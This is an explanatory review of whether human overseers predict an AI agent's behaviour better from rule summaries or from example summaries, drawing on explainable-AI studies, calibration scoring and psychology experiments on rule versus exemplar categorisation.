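# Whether people predict an AI agent better from rules or from examples

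## What it means to predict an agent, and how predictions are scored

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in a series of situations, such as a program that plays a video game, a robot that finds its way through a building, or a language model that works through a long task with software tools. The agent's policy maps each situation to the action it takes there, or to the probabilities of the actions it might take. Programmers rarely write the policy themselves. Many agents learn it through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward for the results of actions. This produces a large set of numbers that people can't read as a description of the agent's behaviour.

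The overseer is the person who must anticipate, check or approve an agent's actions. Overseers cannot watch every action, so they rely on a policy summary, which is a short description or selection meant to convey the agent's behaviour as a whole. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, list the decisions that depend on such a summary: which of several agents to use, how to work alongside one, and how much autonomy to allow it. A summary can state rules or show examples of past behaviour. It is an empirical question which of the two lets people predict the agent better, and with confidence that matches how often they are right. Psychologists and computer scientists have each tested parts of this question.

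### One robot, described twice

Take an invented robot that delivers parcels inside an office building. A rule summary states general conditions and the behaviour that follows from them, in words, in logic or as a decision tree. For this robot three rules might do:

1. If a person is within two metres, the robot stops.
2. If the battery is below 20 percent, the robot drives to the charger.
3. Otherwise the robot takes the shortest route to the next address.

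An example summary shows particular situations and what the agent did in them. Here are six for the same robot:

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Person one metre ahead, battery at 80 percent | Stopped |
| Person five metres ahead, battery at 60 percent | Drove on by the shortest route |
| Person a metre and a half to the left, battery at 45 percent | Stopped |
| Empty corridor, battery at 15 percent, address two doors away | Drove to the charger |
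| Empty corridor, battery at 25 percent | Drove on by the shortest route |
| Nobody near, battery at 70 percent, wet floor on the shortest route | Took a longer corridor |

Amir and colleagues write an example summary as a set of pairs ⟨s₁, a₁⟩, …, ⟨sₖ, aₖ⟩, where each s is a situation, each a is the action the agent took there, and k is the number of examples the reader is willing to review. Reinforcement learning researchers often reserve the term "policy summary" for such selections. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mostly uses it for methods that pick out informative sequences or critical moments. But a list of rules serves the same purpose for an overseer, and comparing the two requires a term that covers both.

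### Four tasks that go by the name of understanding

A study's finding that a summary helped people "understand" an agent depends on what the researchers asked people to do. Four tasks are common.

The most direct test is to predict the agent's next action. The overseer reads a summary of the delivery robot's behavior, then learns of a corridor that was not in the summary and predicts whether the robot will stop, recharge or drive on. Computer scientists call this forward simulation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined it as simulating the model's output "regardless of the true output", so a person who correctly predicts a mistake by the system scores a point. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) warns that the test becomes trivial when the explanation already reveals the output. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring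 Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, avoided this by showing people examples and then asking them to predict the agent's action in nine situations that the examples did not include.

A different task is to identify which of several agents a summary describes. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) gave people a summary and three videos of about 20 seconds, each showing a different agent, and asked which video matched the summary.

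Some researchers ask whether every plan that a rule allows is safe. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed people a starting position in a game of capture the flag and a formal rule that constrained one team's moves, then asked whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win. The question covers everything the rule permits, including behaviour that no agent has yet produced. For example, if the delivery robot stands in a crowd that does not disperse, rule 1 can keep it still until the battery runs flat. An overseer could predict each of the robot's actions correctly without noticing that the rules permit this.

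Finally, people can be asked to judge whether a system's answer is right. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people saw a simulated AI's recommendation and decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of a meal. The AI was sometimes wrong, and people did well if they noticed.

These tasks require different knowledge, so a person can succeed at one and fail at another. A viewer can match a summary to a video by noticing a single difference between the agents. For example, one of the three agents that Admoni and colleagues used chose its moves at random, and a viewer who recognizes this can pick out its video without being able to predict its next move. Checking all permitted plans requires a search for the worst case, which step-by-step prediction does not. Someone who knows food well may catch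 the nutrition system's errors without knowing how it arrived at them.

Buçinca and colleagues ran two tasks on the same 24 pictures of meals, with different groups of people. They explained the AI's decisions either by examples (four similar meals) or in a more rule-like way (the main ingredients it had recognised). People who had to predict the AI's decision were right 64 percent of the time with either kind of explanation. People who had to answer the question themselves did better with examples when the AI was wrong, at 63 percent correct against 48. From the prediction task alone, the researchers would have concluded that the format made no difference to performance.

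Being able to predict an agent also doesn't guarantee being able to state its rule, or the reverse. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 people predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to a curve. Highlighting marked the part of the curve that the decision depended on, with accuracy that varied by group. In the group with fully accurate highlighting, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test cases right, but only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern the AI used. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none. In the group with slightly inaccurate highlighting, 17 people named the right pattern, but nine of them predicted fewer than 16 cases correctly. Some of this may be noise, since abstract shapes are hard to put into words and short answers are hard to code. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*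 (2024) makes the related point that a person can work out a very simple model's output from its parameters alone, without knowing what the model is for.

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) counts a person as understanding something if they have one or more of the relevant abilities. On that view, a summary should be judged by which ability it improves. An overseer who must approve an agent's plans needs a different ability from one who must step in when the agent makes a mistake.

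### Accuracy against chance

A percentage of correct predictions means little unless it is compared with the score from random guessing. When the options are equally likely, that score is one divided by the number of options, which gives 50 percent in the two-class task of Baer and colleagues and about 33 percent for the videos of Admoni and colleagues. In the two settings that Lage and colleagues used, a simulated drug treatment and a grid of coloured tiles, random guessing would score 25 and 20 percent. An accuracy of 45 percent is therefore 20 points above chance in the drug task but 5 points below chance in the two-class task.

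Random guessing is often too low a baseline, because people can beat it with a simple strategy. Siu and colleagues offered three answers: the rule is valid, no plan can satisfy it, or some plan that satisfies it loses. A random guesser would get a third of these right, but half of the rules were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would get 50 percent. In their prediction task, Buçinca and colleagues told people the true fat content of each meal, and the AI was correct on 75 percent of the meals. Anyone who ignored the explanations and always predicted the true answer would have scored about 75 percent, compared with the 64 percent that people averaged.

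Luck affects scores more on short tests. Someone who flips a coin for each of 20 predictions with two possible answers has about a 13 percent chance of getting 13 or more right.

### Calibration and the Brier score

An overseer needs to know when to trust their own predictions, and accuracy alone doesn't show this. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of predictions that turn out right. If a calibrated person makes many predictions with 70 percent confidence, about 70 percent of them will be right. The simplest measure of miscalibration is mean confidence minus mean accuracy. *Metacognition about the past and future*, an experiment on how people judge their own performance, uses this difference as its index of overconfidence.

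Suppose a person reads the three rules for the delivery robot, makes 20 predictions, states 90 percent confidence in each, and gets 13 right. Their accuracy is 65 percent, so the person is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. In the example, each of the 13 correct predictions contributes (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each of the seven wrong ones contributes (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. The total is 0.13 + 5.67 = 5.80, which divided by 20 gives 0.29. A second person who made the same 13 correct predictions but said 65 percent each time would score about 0.23.

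For anyone who states the same probability p throughout and is right in a share q of cases, the arithmetic reduces to

Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the squared overconfidence, here 0.25² = 0.0625, and it accounts for the whole difference between the two people. It vanishes only when p equals q, so nobody can expect to improve their score by stating a confidence they do not have. This was the purpose of the score from the start. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for weather forecasts, because forecasters faced with other scoring systems had reason to hedge or to play the system. A forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is, he wrote, "fooling nobody but himself". (His own version adds up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the figures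 given here.)

A person who says 50 percent to every two-way question gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25, whatever happens. The person who was 90 percent sure scored 0.29, which is worse, even though they predicted the robot correctly more often than chance. With four options, someone who knows nothing and gives each option 25 percent can expect about 0.19, so Brier scores from tasks with different numbers of options can't be compared directly.

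Another person might also be right 13 times but know which of their predictions are less reliable. Suppose they state 80 percent confidence on ten predictions and get eight right, and state 50 percent on the other ten and get five right. Their average confidence is 65 percent and they are calibrated, like the person who said 65 percent every time, but their score is lower, at about 0.21. They are also more useful as an overseer, because they can tell which ten cases to check.

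### Confidence in a prediction and a feeling of understanding

Many user studies skip these measures and ask people at the end how much they agree with a statement such as "I understand how the AI works". Such a rating cannot show calibration, because no level of accuracy corresponds to "agree". At most, a researcher can check whether people who give higher ratings also predict better, and often they hardly do. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 37 percent of the group with the least accurate highlighting agreed that they understood the AI, while the group's predictions were right 52.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing by coin flip.

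Some measures of confidence fall between a general rating and a probability for each prediction. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, a review of research on how people monitor their own memory and thinking, notes that researchers can ask people to estimate what share of their answers were right. This shows whether someone is overconfident overall, but not whether they were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. Siu and colleagues and Admoni and colleagues asked about confidence in every answer, on scales of one to five and one to seven. Such ratings can show whether confidence is higher when people are right, but computing a Brier score from them would require an assumption about what probability each rating stands for. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that simple correlations between confidence and accuracy also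 pick up response biases, such as a habit of using only the top of the scale.

The worst outcome for an overseer is false confidence, which occurs when a summary raises confidence without raising accuracy to match. If a person is 60 percent sure and right on 12 of 20 predictions before reading the summary, then 90 percent sure and right on 13 of 20 afterwards, the summary has mostly done harm. To detect this properly, a study must record people's confidence in each prediction, both with and without the summary.

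### Why rules and examples might differ

A rule covers cases that nobody has seen. The delivery robot's three rules predict what it will do with its battery at 3 percent, although the lowest charge in the examples is 15 percent. A reader of the examples has to extrapolate, or predict outside the range of cases already seen, and guess whether the robot would still head for the charger or shut down. But a rule may be wrong. Under rule 3 the robot takes the shortest route, though it avoided a wet floor. A true rule can also be hard to apply. With a person one metre away and the battery at 10 percent, rules 1 and 2 give different answers, and the list doesn't specify which takes priority. Admoni and colleagues describe a further trade-off in rules drawn from a trained agent. A simplified model of the policy, such as a decision tree, tends to lose accuracy as it becomes easier to read.

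An example describes a single case, so the reader has to generalise from it. If a dog sits one metre ahead of the robot, someone with the rules predicts that the robot drives on, because a dog is not a person. Someone with the examples may find the scene very similar to the one with a person a metre ahead and predict that the robot stops. Psychologists have models of both kinds of prediction. In a rule model, people apply an abstract condition, perhaps with stored exceptions. In an exemplar model, they judge a new case by its similarity to remembered cases. Lage and colleagues add that people may infer the agent's goal from the examples and then predict whatever serves it. The robot will stop for the dog if its sensor reacts to anything warm, but drive on if the sensor recognises only human shapes. Neither the rules nor the examples describe the sensor, yet either reader could be 90 percent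 sure of their prediction.

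## Categorisation experiments: do people learn rules or remember cases?

Psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about whether people learn a rule from examples of a category or only remember the cases. In most experiments on the question, people sort items one at a time into category A or category B, and the experimenter tells them after each answer whether it was right. Then they sort new items without feedback, where guessing would get 50 percent right on average. Sorting a new item means predicting from past cases, much as an overseer predicts what an agent will do in a situation that the agent's summary leaves out.

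### Nine training cards

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, ran four such experiments with 32 people in each. In the second, the items were cards with geometric shapes that differed in colour, form, size and number. Each feature had two values, so four digits describe a card. People learned nine cards:

- Category A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111
- Category B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

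Cards with more 1s tend to belong to A, but no single feature separates the categories. A rule that uses only the first feature, or only the third, gets seven of the nine cards right. The 32 participants went through the cards up to 16 times, and 19 of them completed a run without errors.

Medin and Schaffer tested a popular theory that people average the cases into a prototype, or typical member, and judge new items by their distance from it. The prototype of A is 1111. Card 1110 differs from it in one feature and card 1010 in two, so the theory predicts that 1110 should be easier to learn. But 1010 is one feature away from two other A cards and no B cards, while 1110 is one feature away from one A card and two B cards. Someone who relies on memory of similar cards should therefore find 1110 harder. People averaged 4.9 errors on 1110 and 3.3 on 1010. When Medin and Schaffer repeated the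 experiment with drawings of faces, people again made more errors on 1110, but the difference was reliable only among the 14 people who mastered the task.

After training, people sorted the nine old cards and seven new ones, and said each time whether they were guessing, sure or somewhere in between. On the new card 0100 they were sure 16 times, and all 16 answers were B. On the new card 0101 they were sure 17 times, but six of those answers were A and 11 were B. The new cards had no official category, but whichever answer had been correct for 0101, at least six of the sure answers would have been wrong. Medin and Schaffer suggest that confidence depends on how easily a similar case comes to mind, whatever its category. If so, a summary made of examples could make an overseer confident about a new situation because it resembles several of the examples, even when the agent did different things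 in them. People also mistook 87 percent of the new cards for old ones.

### Similarity as a product

The context model, which Medin and Schaffer proposed to explain these results, is an exemplar model in which similarity is a product over features. A match contributes 1. A mismatch contributes a value between 0 and 1, which is lower for features that the person attends to. The probability of answering A for item i is then

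P(A | i) = (sum of similarities to stored A cases) ÷ (sum of similarities to all stored cases).

Because the values multiply, one mismatch on an important feature can outweigh any number of matches. A mannequin resembles a human being in many ways, but people don't conclude that it is one. Multiplication also gives the most similar cases most of the influence. If every mismatch has the value 0.2, a case that differs on one feature has a similarity of 0.2, while a case that differs on three has a similarity of only 0.008.

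Robert Nosofsky extended the model in the 1980s to features that vary by degree, such as length. In his generalised context model, the similarity of items i and j falls exponentially with the distance between them:

s(i, j) = exp(−c × Σₘ wₘ |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|)

Here xᵢₘ is the value of item i on feature m, the attention weights wₘ add up to 1, and c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. This version adds up the differences feature by feature, which suits features that people can attend to separately. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explains that the choice rule stays the same, so the person still sums the similarities to each category and compares the totals. For features with only two values, coded 0 and 1, each mismatch multiplies similarity by exp(−c × wₘ), so the model reduces to the context model.

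### A simple rule with exceptions

Nosofsky also helped to develop the main rival, RULEX, a rule model that also stores exceptions (Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley, 1994, *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*). *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning* (Palmeri and Nosofsky, 1993) describes the model's steps.

1. The learner picks a feature, more often a noticeable one, and tests whether it predicts the category perfectly. After an error, the learner drops it and tries another.
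2. If no feature works perfectly, the learner settles for one that works well enough. A rule must be right about 60 percent of the time to stay under test, and must usually pass a stricter standard before the learner keeps it.
3. If no single feature passes, the learner tries rules that combine features.
4. Once there is a rule, the learner starts to store the cases that break it. Storage is partly a matter of chance, and an exception may include only some features of the case.

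To judge a new item, the learner first checks the stored exceptions, then applies the rule, and guesses if neither fits. Several steps involve chance, so two people who see the same cases can end up with different rules and exceptions.

### One case on which the models disagree

Suppose someone has watched the delivery robot six times and noted each time whether a person was near, whether the floor was tile or carpet, and whether it was morning or afternoon. They must now predict what it will do on carpet in the afternoon with a person near. The last column shows how similar each past case is to this new one, with similarity multiplied by 0.2 for each feature that differs. That value is close to the 0.14 to 0.18 that best fitted how people sorted the cards in 1978.

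| Person near | Floor | Time | What the robot did | Similarity to the new case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Tile | Morning | Stopped | 0.04 |
| Yes | Tile | Afternoon | Stopped | 0.2 |
| Yes | Carpet | Morning | Drove on | 0.2 |
| No | Carpet | Afternoon | Drove on | 0.2 |
| No | Tile | Afternoon | Drove on | 0.04 |
| No | Tile | Morning | Drove on | 0.008 |

The similarities to the "stopped" cases add up to 0.24 and those to the "drove on" cases to 0.448. The context model therefore gives a probability of 0.448 ÷ 0.688, or 65 percent, that the person predicts "drives on".

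In RULEX, the person would most likely settle on the rule that the robot stops when someone is near, which fits five of the six cases. A rule about the floor fits at most four. The third case becomes an exception, and the prediction depends on how much of it the person remembers. If they stored all three of its features, it doesn't match the new case, which is in the afternoon, so they apply the rule and predict "stops". If they stored only "someone near, on carpet", it does match, and they predict "drives on".

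The disagreement is weaker than it seems because the generalised context model lets attention vary between features. Equal attention to the three features gives the value of 0.2 when c is about 4.8. Suppose c stays the same, but the person gives 80 percent of their attention to whether someone is near and 10 percent to each of the other features. A mismatch on the first feature then multiplies similarity by 0.02, a mismatch on floor or time multiplies it by 0.62, and the probability of "stops" rises from 35 to 60 percent. The person is still comparing cases without a rule, but almost only on the feature that a rule would use. Nosofsky and Johansen defend the exemplar view in this way, arguing that many results that look like rule learning or prototype learning also follow from stored cases with selective attention.

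### Averages that describe nobody

One way around this flexibility is to look at each person's whole set of answers. Palmeri and Nosofsky taught the nine-item structure to 227 students, using drawings of rocket ships instead of cards, and then tested them on the seven new items. There are 128 ways to sort seven items into two categories, but the better half of the learners produced only 31 of them, and three stood out. Two of the three are exactly what a one-feature rule produces, and the third is what similarity to the stored cases would suggest. The table compares them with the answers people gave to the new cards in 1978.

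| New item | Rule on the first feature | Rule on the third feature | Similarity to stored cases | Share who answered A in 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | A | B | A | 59% |
| 1000 | A | B | B | 31% |
| 1111 | A | A | A | 94% |
| 0010 | B | A | B | 34% |
| 0101 | B | B | B | 50% |
| 0011 | B | A | A | 62% |
| 0100 | B | B | B | 16% |

RULEX and an exemplar model with learned attention each accounted for about 99 percent of the variance in the average answers, so the averages could not distinguish between them. RULEX explained 68 percent of the variance in how often each individual pattern of answers occurred, but greatly underestimated the similarity pattern. The exemplar model explained 51 percent and underestimated both rule patterns. When the researchers asked afterwards, some students said they had used simple rules and others said they had merely memorised the rockets. This suggests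 that the group contained both kinds of learner, and Palmeri and Nosofsky found in a preliminary test that a mixture of the two models fitted much better than either model alone.

The 1978 averages have the same weakness. In the second experiment, the context model's predictions for the sorting test had a rank correlation of 0.81 with people's answers, compared with 0.79 for the best model that adds up the evidence from each feature. The case for stored examples rested mainly on specific comparisons, such as 1110 against 1010.

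### When people use rules and when they use cases

Whether people use rules or remembered cases depends partly on practice. Johansen and Palmeri (2002), in *Are there representational shifts during category learning?*, tested individuals on critical new items at several points during learning. Early on, people tended to generalise from a single informative feature, as they would with a simple rule. Later, their answers looked more like comparisons with stored cases. An overseer who reads six examples once is closer to the early stage, and may well look for one feature that explains them all.

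Rouder and Ratcliff (2006), in *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*, conclude that the items also matter, with people using rules when items are easy to confuse and remembered cases when items are distinct. They agree that learning starts with rules, and propose that people only gradually learn the features that tell complex items apart. People would then use a rule to predict what the delivery robot does in near-identical corridors, but would predict what it does in the flooded lobby by remembering what it did there before.

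People also differ in how they learn, and these differences carry over from task to task. McDaniel and colleagues taught people to predict one quantity from another, using only examples near the bottom of a V-shaped relation. Everyone who learned the task could predict new values in that range. Outside it, some people continued the arms of the V, while others gave flat answers no higher than those they had seen. The people who continued the arms were also more likely to find the rule in a second, unrelated task.

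Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, gave 96 people five tasks that distinguish rule learning from exemplar learning. In one, people learned which made-up words name animals and which name plants. Words ending in k, such as "lonsink", name animals, and words ending in t name plants. The new word "lonsint" resembles "lonsink" but names a plant under the rule. Of the 80 people who had learned the training words well enough to be included, the researchers classed 60 as exemplar learners based on how they sorted new words. Exemplar learners were also the majority in the V-shaped task, at 43 of 71.

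Four of the five tasks shared a strategy factor, though the correlations between them were modest (0.10 to 0.40). The fifth task, about foods whose effects reverse when people eat them together, hardly fitted this factor. The factor had almost no correlation with working memory (0.03). Some earlier studies had found that people with more working memory were more likely to use rules, and Herzog and Goldwater are more sure that strategy and working memory are distinct than that they are unrelated.

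Many people who rely on remembered cases did not set out to. Of 44 people asked about a shape-sorting task, 17 said they had looked for a rule and failed to find one. Others switch strategy when the first one works badly. So a test of this kind does not divide overseers into two fixed types, though it may still predict something useful. In university biology and chemistry courses, students who extended the V did better on exam questions that applied ideas to new material, but not on questions about material they had already seen. The chemistry research included more than 800 students, according to Chemistry World.

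### Predictions outside the range of past cases

The two kinds of model can usually produce similar predictions within the range of familiar cases. Their predictions differ more outside that range, because a person who only retrieves the most similar stored case cannot give an answer they haven't already learned.

DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997), in *Extrapolation*, trained 108 students to predict how strongly an unknown substance arouses people. A bar on the screen showed the dose, on a scale from 0 to 100, and students set a second bar to the level of arousal they expected, on a scale from 0 to 250. They made 200 predictions and saw the correct level after each, but every dose lay between 30 and 70. The test had 45 new doses without feedback: 15 below the training range, 15 inside it and 15 above. For a third of the students the true relation was a straight line, for a third an exponential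 curve, and for a third an arch:

arousal = 210 − (dose − 50)² ÷ 12.

By the end of training, students in all three groups missed by about 2.4 units on average, and by 3.2 on the new doses inside the range. These errors don't show whether students had learned a rule or remembered the cases well. Outside the range, the arch falls steeply. At a dose of 0 or 100, someone who had the formula would answer about 2, which is the true level, while a pure exemplar learner would answer about 177, the lowest level students saw in training.

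Of the 36 students who learned the arch, 29 extrapolated at both ends, five at the low end only, and two at neither. The two gave flat answers at levels they had seen in training, as a simple exemplar model predicts. On average, the 29 did not follow the arch either. Their predictions fell to about 63 at one end of the scale and 81 at the other, while a straight line continuing the arch's slope from the edge of the training range would reach about 77. Students who learned a straight line instead of the arch also underestimated it at both ends, although the rule was very simple and they had been accurate inside the training range.

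DeLosh and colleagues tested four models against these results. Two rule models failed because they either reproduced the true function where people deviated from it or deviated in the wrong way. A pure exemplar model could not extrapolate far enough. The best model was a hybrid that stores individual cases but answers by drawing a straight line through the remembered cases nearest to the new one. On this account, people don't store a formula but build a local rule from remembered cases when they need one. In a second experiment, 24 students were told only to learn each pair, with no mention of any relation, and produced almost the same curve.

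Extrapolation is difficult for exemplar models of categories too. In experiments that Erickson and Kruschke published in 1998 and 2002, most items followed a rule and a few were exceptions, as with the robot on carpet. The critical test items were new and resembled a known exception more than anything else people had seen. *Rule-based extrapolation* (Denton, Kruschke and Erickson, 2008) reports that people still tended to answer by the rule, and describes this as a continuing challenge for exemplar models. Erickson and Kruschke proposed a hybrid model in which a rule and a memory for cases both contribute, with more weight on whichever suits the item. Nosofsky has also moved towards a hybrid for cases far from the training items. His home page lists a 2022 paper with Hu that offers a mixed exemplar and logical-rule account.

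Failure to extrapolate correctly is weaker evidence of memorising than success is of rule learning. In the V-shaped task, 12 of the 28 people whom Herzog and Goldwater counted as rule learners predicted a zigzag, in which the line keeps changing direction. The training values fit a zigzag as well as they fit a V. Those 12 had found a different rule from the one the researchers intended, and a score based on distance from the V would have classed them as memorisers. *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning* (2021) is named for the same concern. An overseer can likewise infer a rule that fits a handful of examples but fails on the next case.

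### Did the nine cards favour memorising?

At least 30 experiments have used the structure of five A items and four B items. Smith and Minda reviewed them in 2000 and objected that this structure strongly encourages memorising, because there are only nine items, people see them repeatedly, and the items within each category are not very alike. Two different items from the same category share on average 1.9 of their four features, compared with 1.65 for two items from different categories. When categories overlap this much, learning each item separately is a sensible way to do the task, so the results are weak evidence about how people handle larger and better organised categories.

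This is a good objection to treating the 1978 results as a general law, but it does less damage to the idea that people sometimes predict from stored cases. Medin and Schaffer had already pointed out that nobody had shown natural categories to be neatly separable. The structure doesn't force people to memorise, either, since two of the three common patterns in the rocket experiment came from one-feature rules. Later work has also tested exemplar models on more realistic material. In *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel taught novices to sort pictures of rocks into the categories that geologists use, and the exemplar model again accounted well for how they classified rocks they had not studied. But rocks vary on many features, and few beginners could put a rule for them into words, so this may be another setting that favours memory.

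### From learners to overseers

The people in these experiments formed their own rules over many trials with feedback. An overseer receives a summary that someone else has written or selected, and may never learn whether a prediction was right. A reader of a rule summary knows only the exceptions that the writer included, whereas someone who found the rule by trial and error has also seen where it fails. The reader may not even use the rule, since people who are given one sometimes still answer by similarity to cases they remember. The experimenters also chose the features, and four of them were enough to describe a card completely. An overseer who reads about a robot in a corridor has to decide which details matter, such as whether the floor is carpeted.

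Differences in memory are perhaps less of an obstacle, because an overseer can keep the examples in view. Medin and Schaffer tried something close to this at the end of their first experiment. They laid all six cards, three from group A and three from group B, on the table and asked people to place six new cards in one group or the other. Three of the new cards were one feature away from two A cards and from no B card, while the other three were one feature away from one card of each group. A model that adds up evidence feature by feature predicts that people will be as sure of placing the first three in A as of placing the other three in B. They were surer about the first three, as the context model predicts, so similarity to particular cases guided them even when they had nothing to remember. However, these people had learned the six cards a week earlier, and they only had to predict a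 letter. Lage and colleagues used a simulated medical agent to study whether similarity also explains how people predict an agent they have never trained on.

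## People told the rule who still follow remembered cases

Remembered cases can influence people even when they know a rule that sorts every item correctly. In *Specializing the operation of an explicit rule*, Allen and Brooks (1991) gave people such a rule for invented animals, let them practise on eight drawings, and then asked them to sort new ones. People were slower, less accurate or both on new animals that closely resembled a practised animal from the opposite category, although the rule still gave the right answer. An overseer who reads a rule with a few examples could make the same kind of mistake.

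### Builders and Diggers

Under one version of the rule, an animal is a Builder if it has at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. Otherwise it is a Digger. Neck and tail length also varied, but had no bearing on the category. Each new animal was a copy of a practised one with the spots added or removed. Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, list the animals in this design, including these two pairs:

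| Practised animal | Category | New animal | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six legs, round body, no spots, short neck, long tail | Digger | The same with spots | Builder |
| Two legs, round body, no spots, short neck, short tail | Digger | The same with spots | Digger |

In the top row, the spots raise the number of Builder features from one to two, which changes the category. The new animal is a misleading look-alike, because anyone who repeats the remembered answer for the practised animal will be wrong. In the bottom row, the number rises only from zero to one and the old answer is still right, so the new animal is a helpful look-alike.

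A person who uses only the rule should do equally well on helpful and misleading look-alikes. A person who only copies the answer for the most similar practised animal would get every helpful look-alike right and every misleading one wrong. The difference in error rates between the two kinds therefore measures how much remembered cases influence people who know the rule. Guessing would give a 50 percent error rate on both.

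Allen's doctoral thesis on the same design, *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules* (1990), reports that people classified some misleading look-alikes correctly and usually noticed their mistakes immediately. This suggests that they still had the rule in mind and perhaps used it to check their answers. When they concentrated on accuracy, they took much longer but still had trouble with the misleading look-alikes. When asked why they had made errors, fewer than half considered the resemblance to old animals.

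### A harder test of the effect

The comparison had two flaws that could make people do worse on misleading look-alikes even if they remembered no earlier animals. Other researchers had noticed both before Thibaut and Gelaes set out to remove them. First, the rule listed spots last. A person who checks the features in order needs all three for a misleading look-alike, because its legs and body always point to opposite categories, but only the first two for a helpful one. Second, animals with all three Builder features or none are easy to sort, and the new animals of this kind were always helpful look-alikes.

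Thibaut and Gelaes moved spots to the middle of the rule and compared only animals that required all three checks. Their 24 students first sorted eight animals five times each, with feedback, and had the rule on paper in front of them throughout. With these changes, the gap almost disappeared. It returned when the researchers put the easier animals back into the analysis, but the students had also been slower on the practised versions of the misleading animals, so those animals were simply harder to sort.

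They then made the new animals look more like the practised ones by changing body shape instead of spots. Ten new students, who saw the drawings for 0.3 seconds, had picked the animal with the altered body as the closer match 76 percent of the time. Among 20 others, who were tested with these animals, the change produced a very large gap.

| What changed, and which animals count | Errors, helpful | Errors, misleading | Time, helpful | Time, misleading |
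|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots, all animals | 3% | 16% | 1,370 ms | 1,672 ms |
| Spots, only animals that need three checks | 6% | 10% | 1,519 ms | 1,576 ms |
| Body shape, only animals that need three checks | 3% | 45% | 1,644 ms | 2,270 ms |

The students in the bottom row had done about equally well on the practised versions of both kinds, so this time the particular animals don't explain the result. Even with a perfect rule in view, these students scored close to the guessing rate on the misleading look-alikes. That score is imprecise because each student saw only two misleading look-alikes that needed three checks, but the score across all four misleading look-alikes each student saw was nearly the same (43 percent). The null result in the middle row is also not conclusive, because the experiment had a good chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points but could easily have missed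 a gap of five.

### What weakens the influence of old cases

Close resemblance between new and practised animals seems to matter most. Regehr and Brooks found no gap in 1993 when the neck and tail changed along with the spots, making a new animal look quite different from its practised counterpart. Allen found that the effect also did not occur when people saw written lists of features instead of drawings, probably because the lists look much alike and are hard to remember individually.

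Thibaut and Gelaes cut the animal drawings into parts, scattered them around the screen and still found a gap, though a smaller one. This counts against the once common view that people had to see each animal as a distinctive whole. In a preliminary version, where each part always appeared in the same place, they found no gap. They suspect that people learned where the relevant parts were and ignored the rest. A familiar detail, such as a particular tail, may be enough to remind people of an old case if they have to look at it.

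Misleading look-alikes also disrupted people more when most of the other animals were old ones. This may partly explain why the gap was so small in the controlled experiment with spots, where people saw only four old animals before the new ones. Allen reports that people could suppress the influence of remembered cases, and did so when the answers they had learned earlier contradicted the current rule for nearly every item.

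The effect of practice is less clear. Allen concludes that for some common kinds of material, similarity to old cases may become more important as people practise. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe the opposite in problem solving, where learners begin by copying a worked example, then develop general rules and stop returning to the example. The tasks differ in that Allen's participants had the rule from the start and gained memorable cases with known answers through practice.

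### Illustrations that should make no difference

The Builder rule is unusual because applying it requires counting features. Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos (2002), in *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application*, object that such a rule amounts to describing a typical Builder and asking whether an animal is similar enough to it. People given such a rule might start comparing animals overall, including on features that aren't in the rule.

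Their own experiment used geometric figures. For one group, a good figure had to have a cross in the middle, a curly line on top and a downward-pointing triangle at the sides. Another group had a rule about the triangle alone. Everyone looked through 12 illustrations of good figures three times, at their own pace, then judged 96 new figures and saw the illustrations again after each quarter of the test. This procedure is much closer to reading a summary than 40 rounds of sorting with feedback would be. Half of the new figures obeyed the rule. Within each half, some closely resembled an illustration, and others differed from the illustrations in two further features that the rule did not mention.

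With the three-feature rule, people wrongly rejected 4.6 percent of the good figures that resembled an illustration and 6.1 percent of those that didn't. They also judged the similar ones about 60 milliseconds faster. Both differences were reliable but small. With the one-feature rule, people made errors on under 3 percent of all figures, and resemblance had no reliable overall effect.

The figures that broke the rule are more relevant to an overseer. Some matched an illustration in everything except one feature that the rule required. People wrongly accepted 9.1 percent of these close matches and 10.6 percent of the less familiar rule-breakers, a difference that could easily be chance. If the illustrations had pulled people towards the wrong answer, people should have accepted the close matches more often. So illustrations of a clear rule can affect how people apply it without making them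 accept rule-breakers that resemble the illustrations. It may matter that all 12 illustrations followed the rule, and that nobody had practised giving an answer to them.

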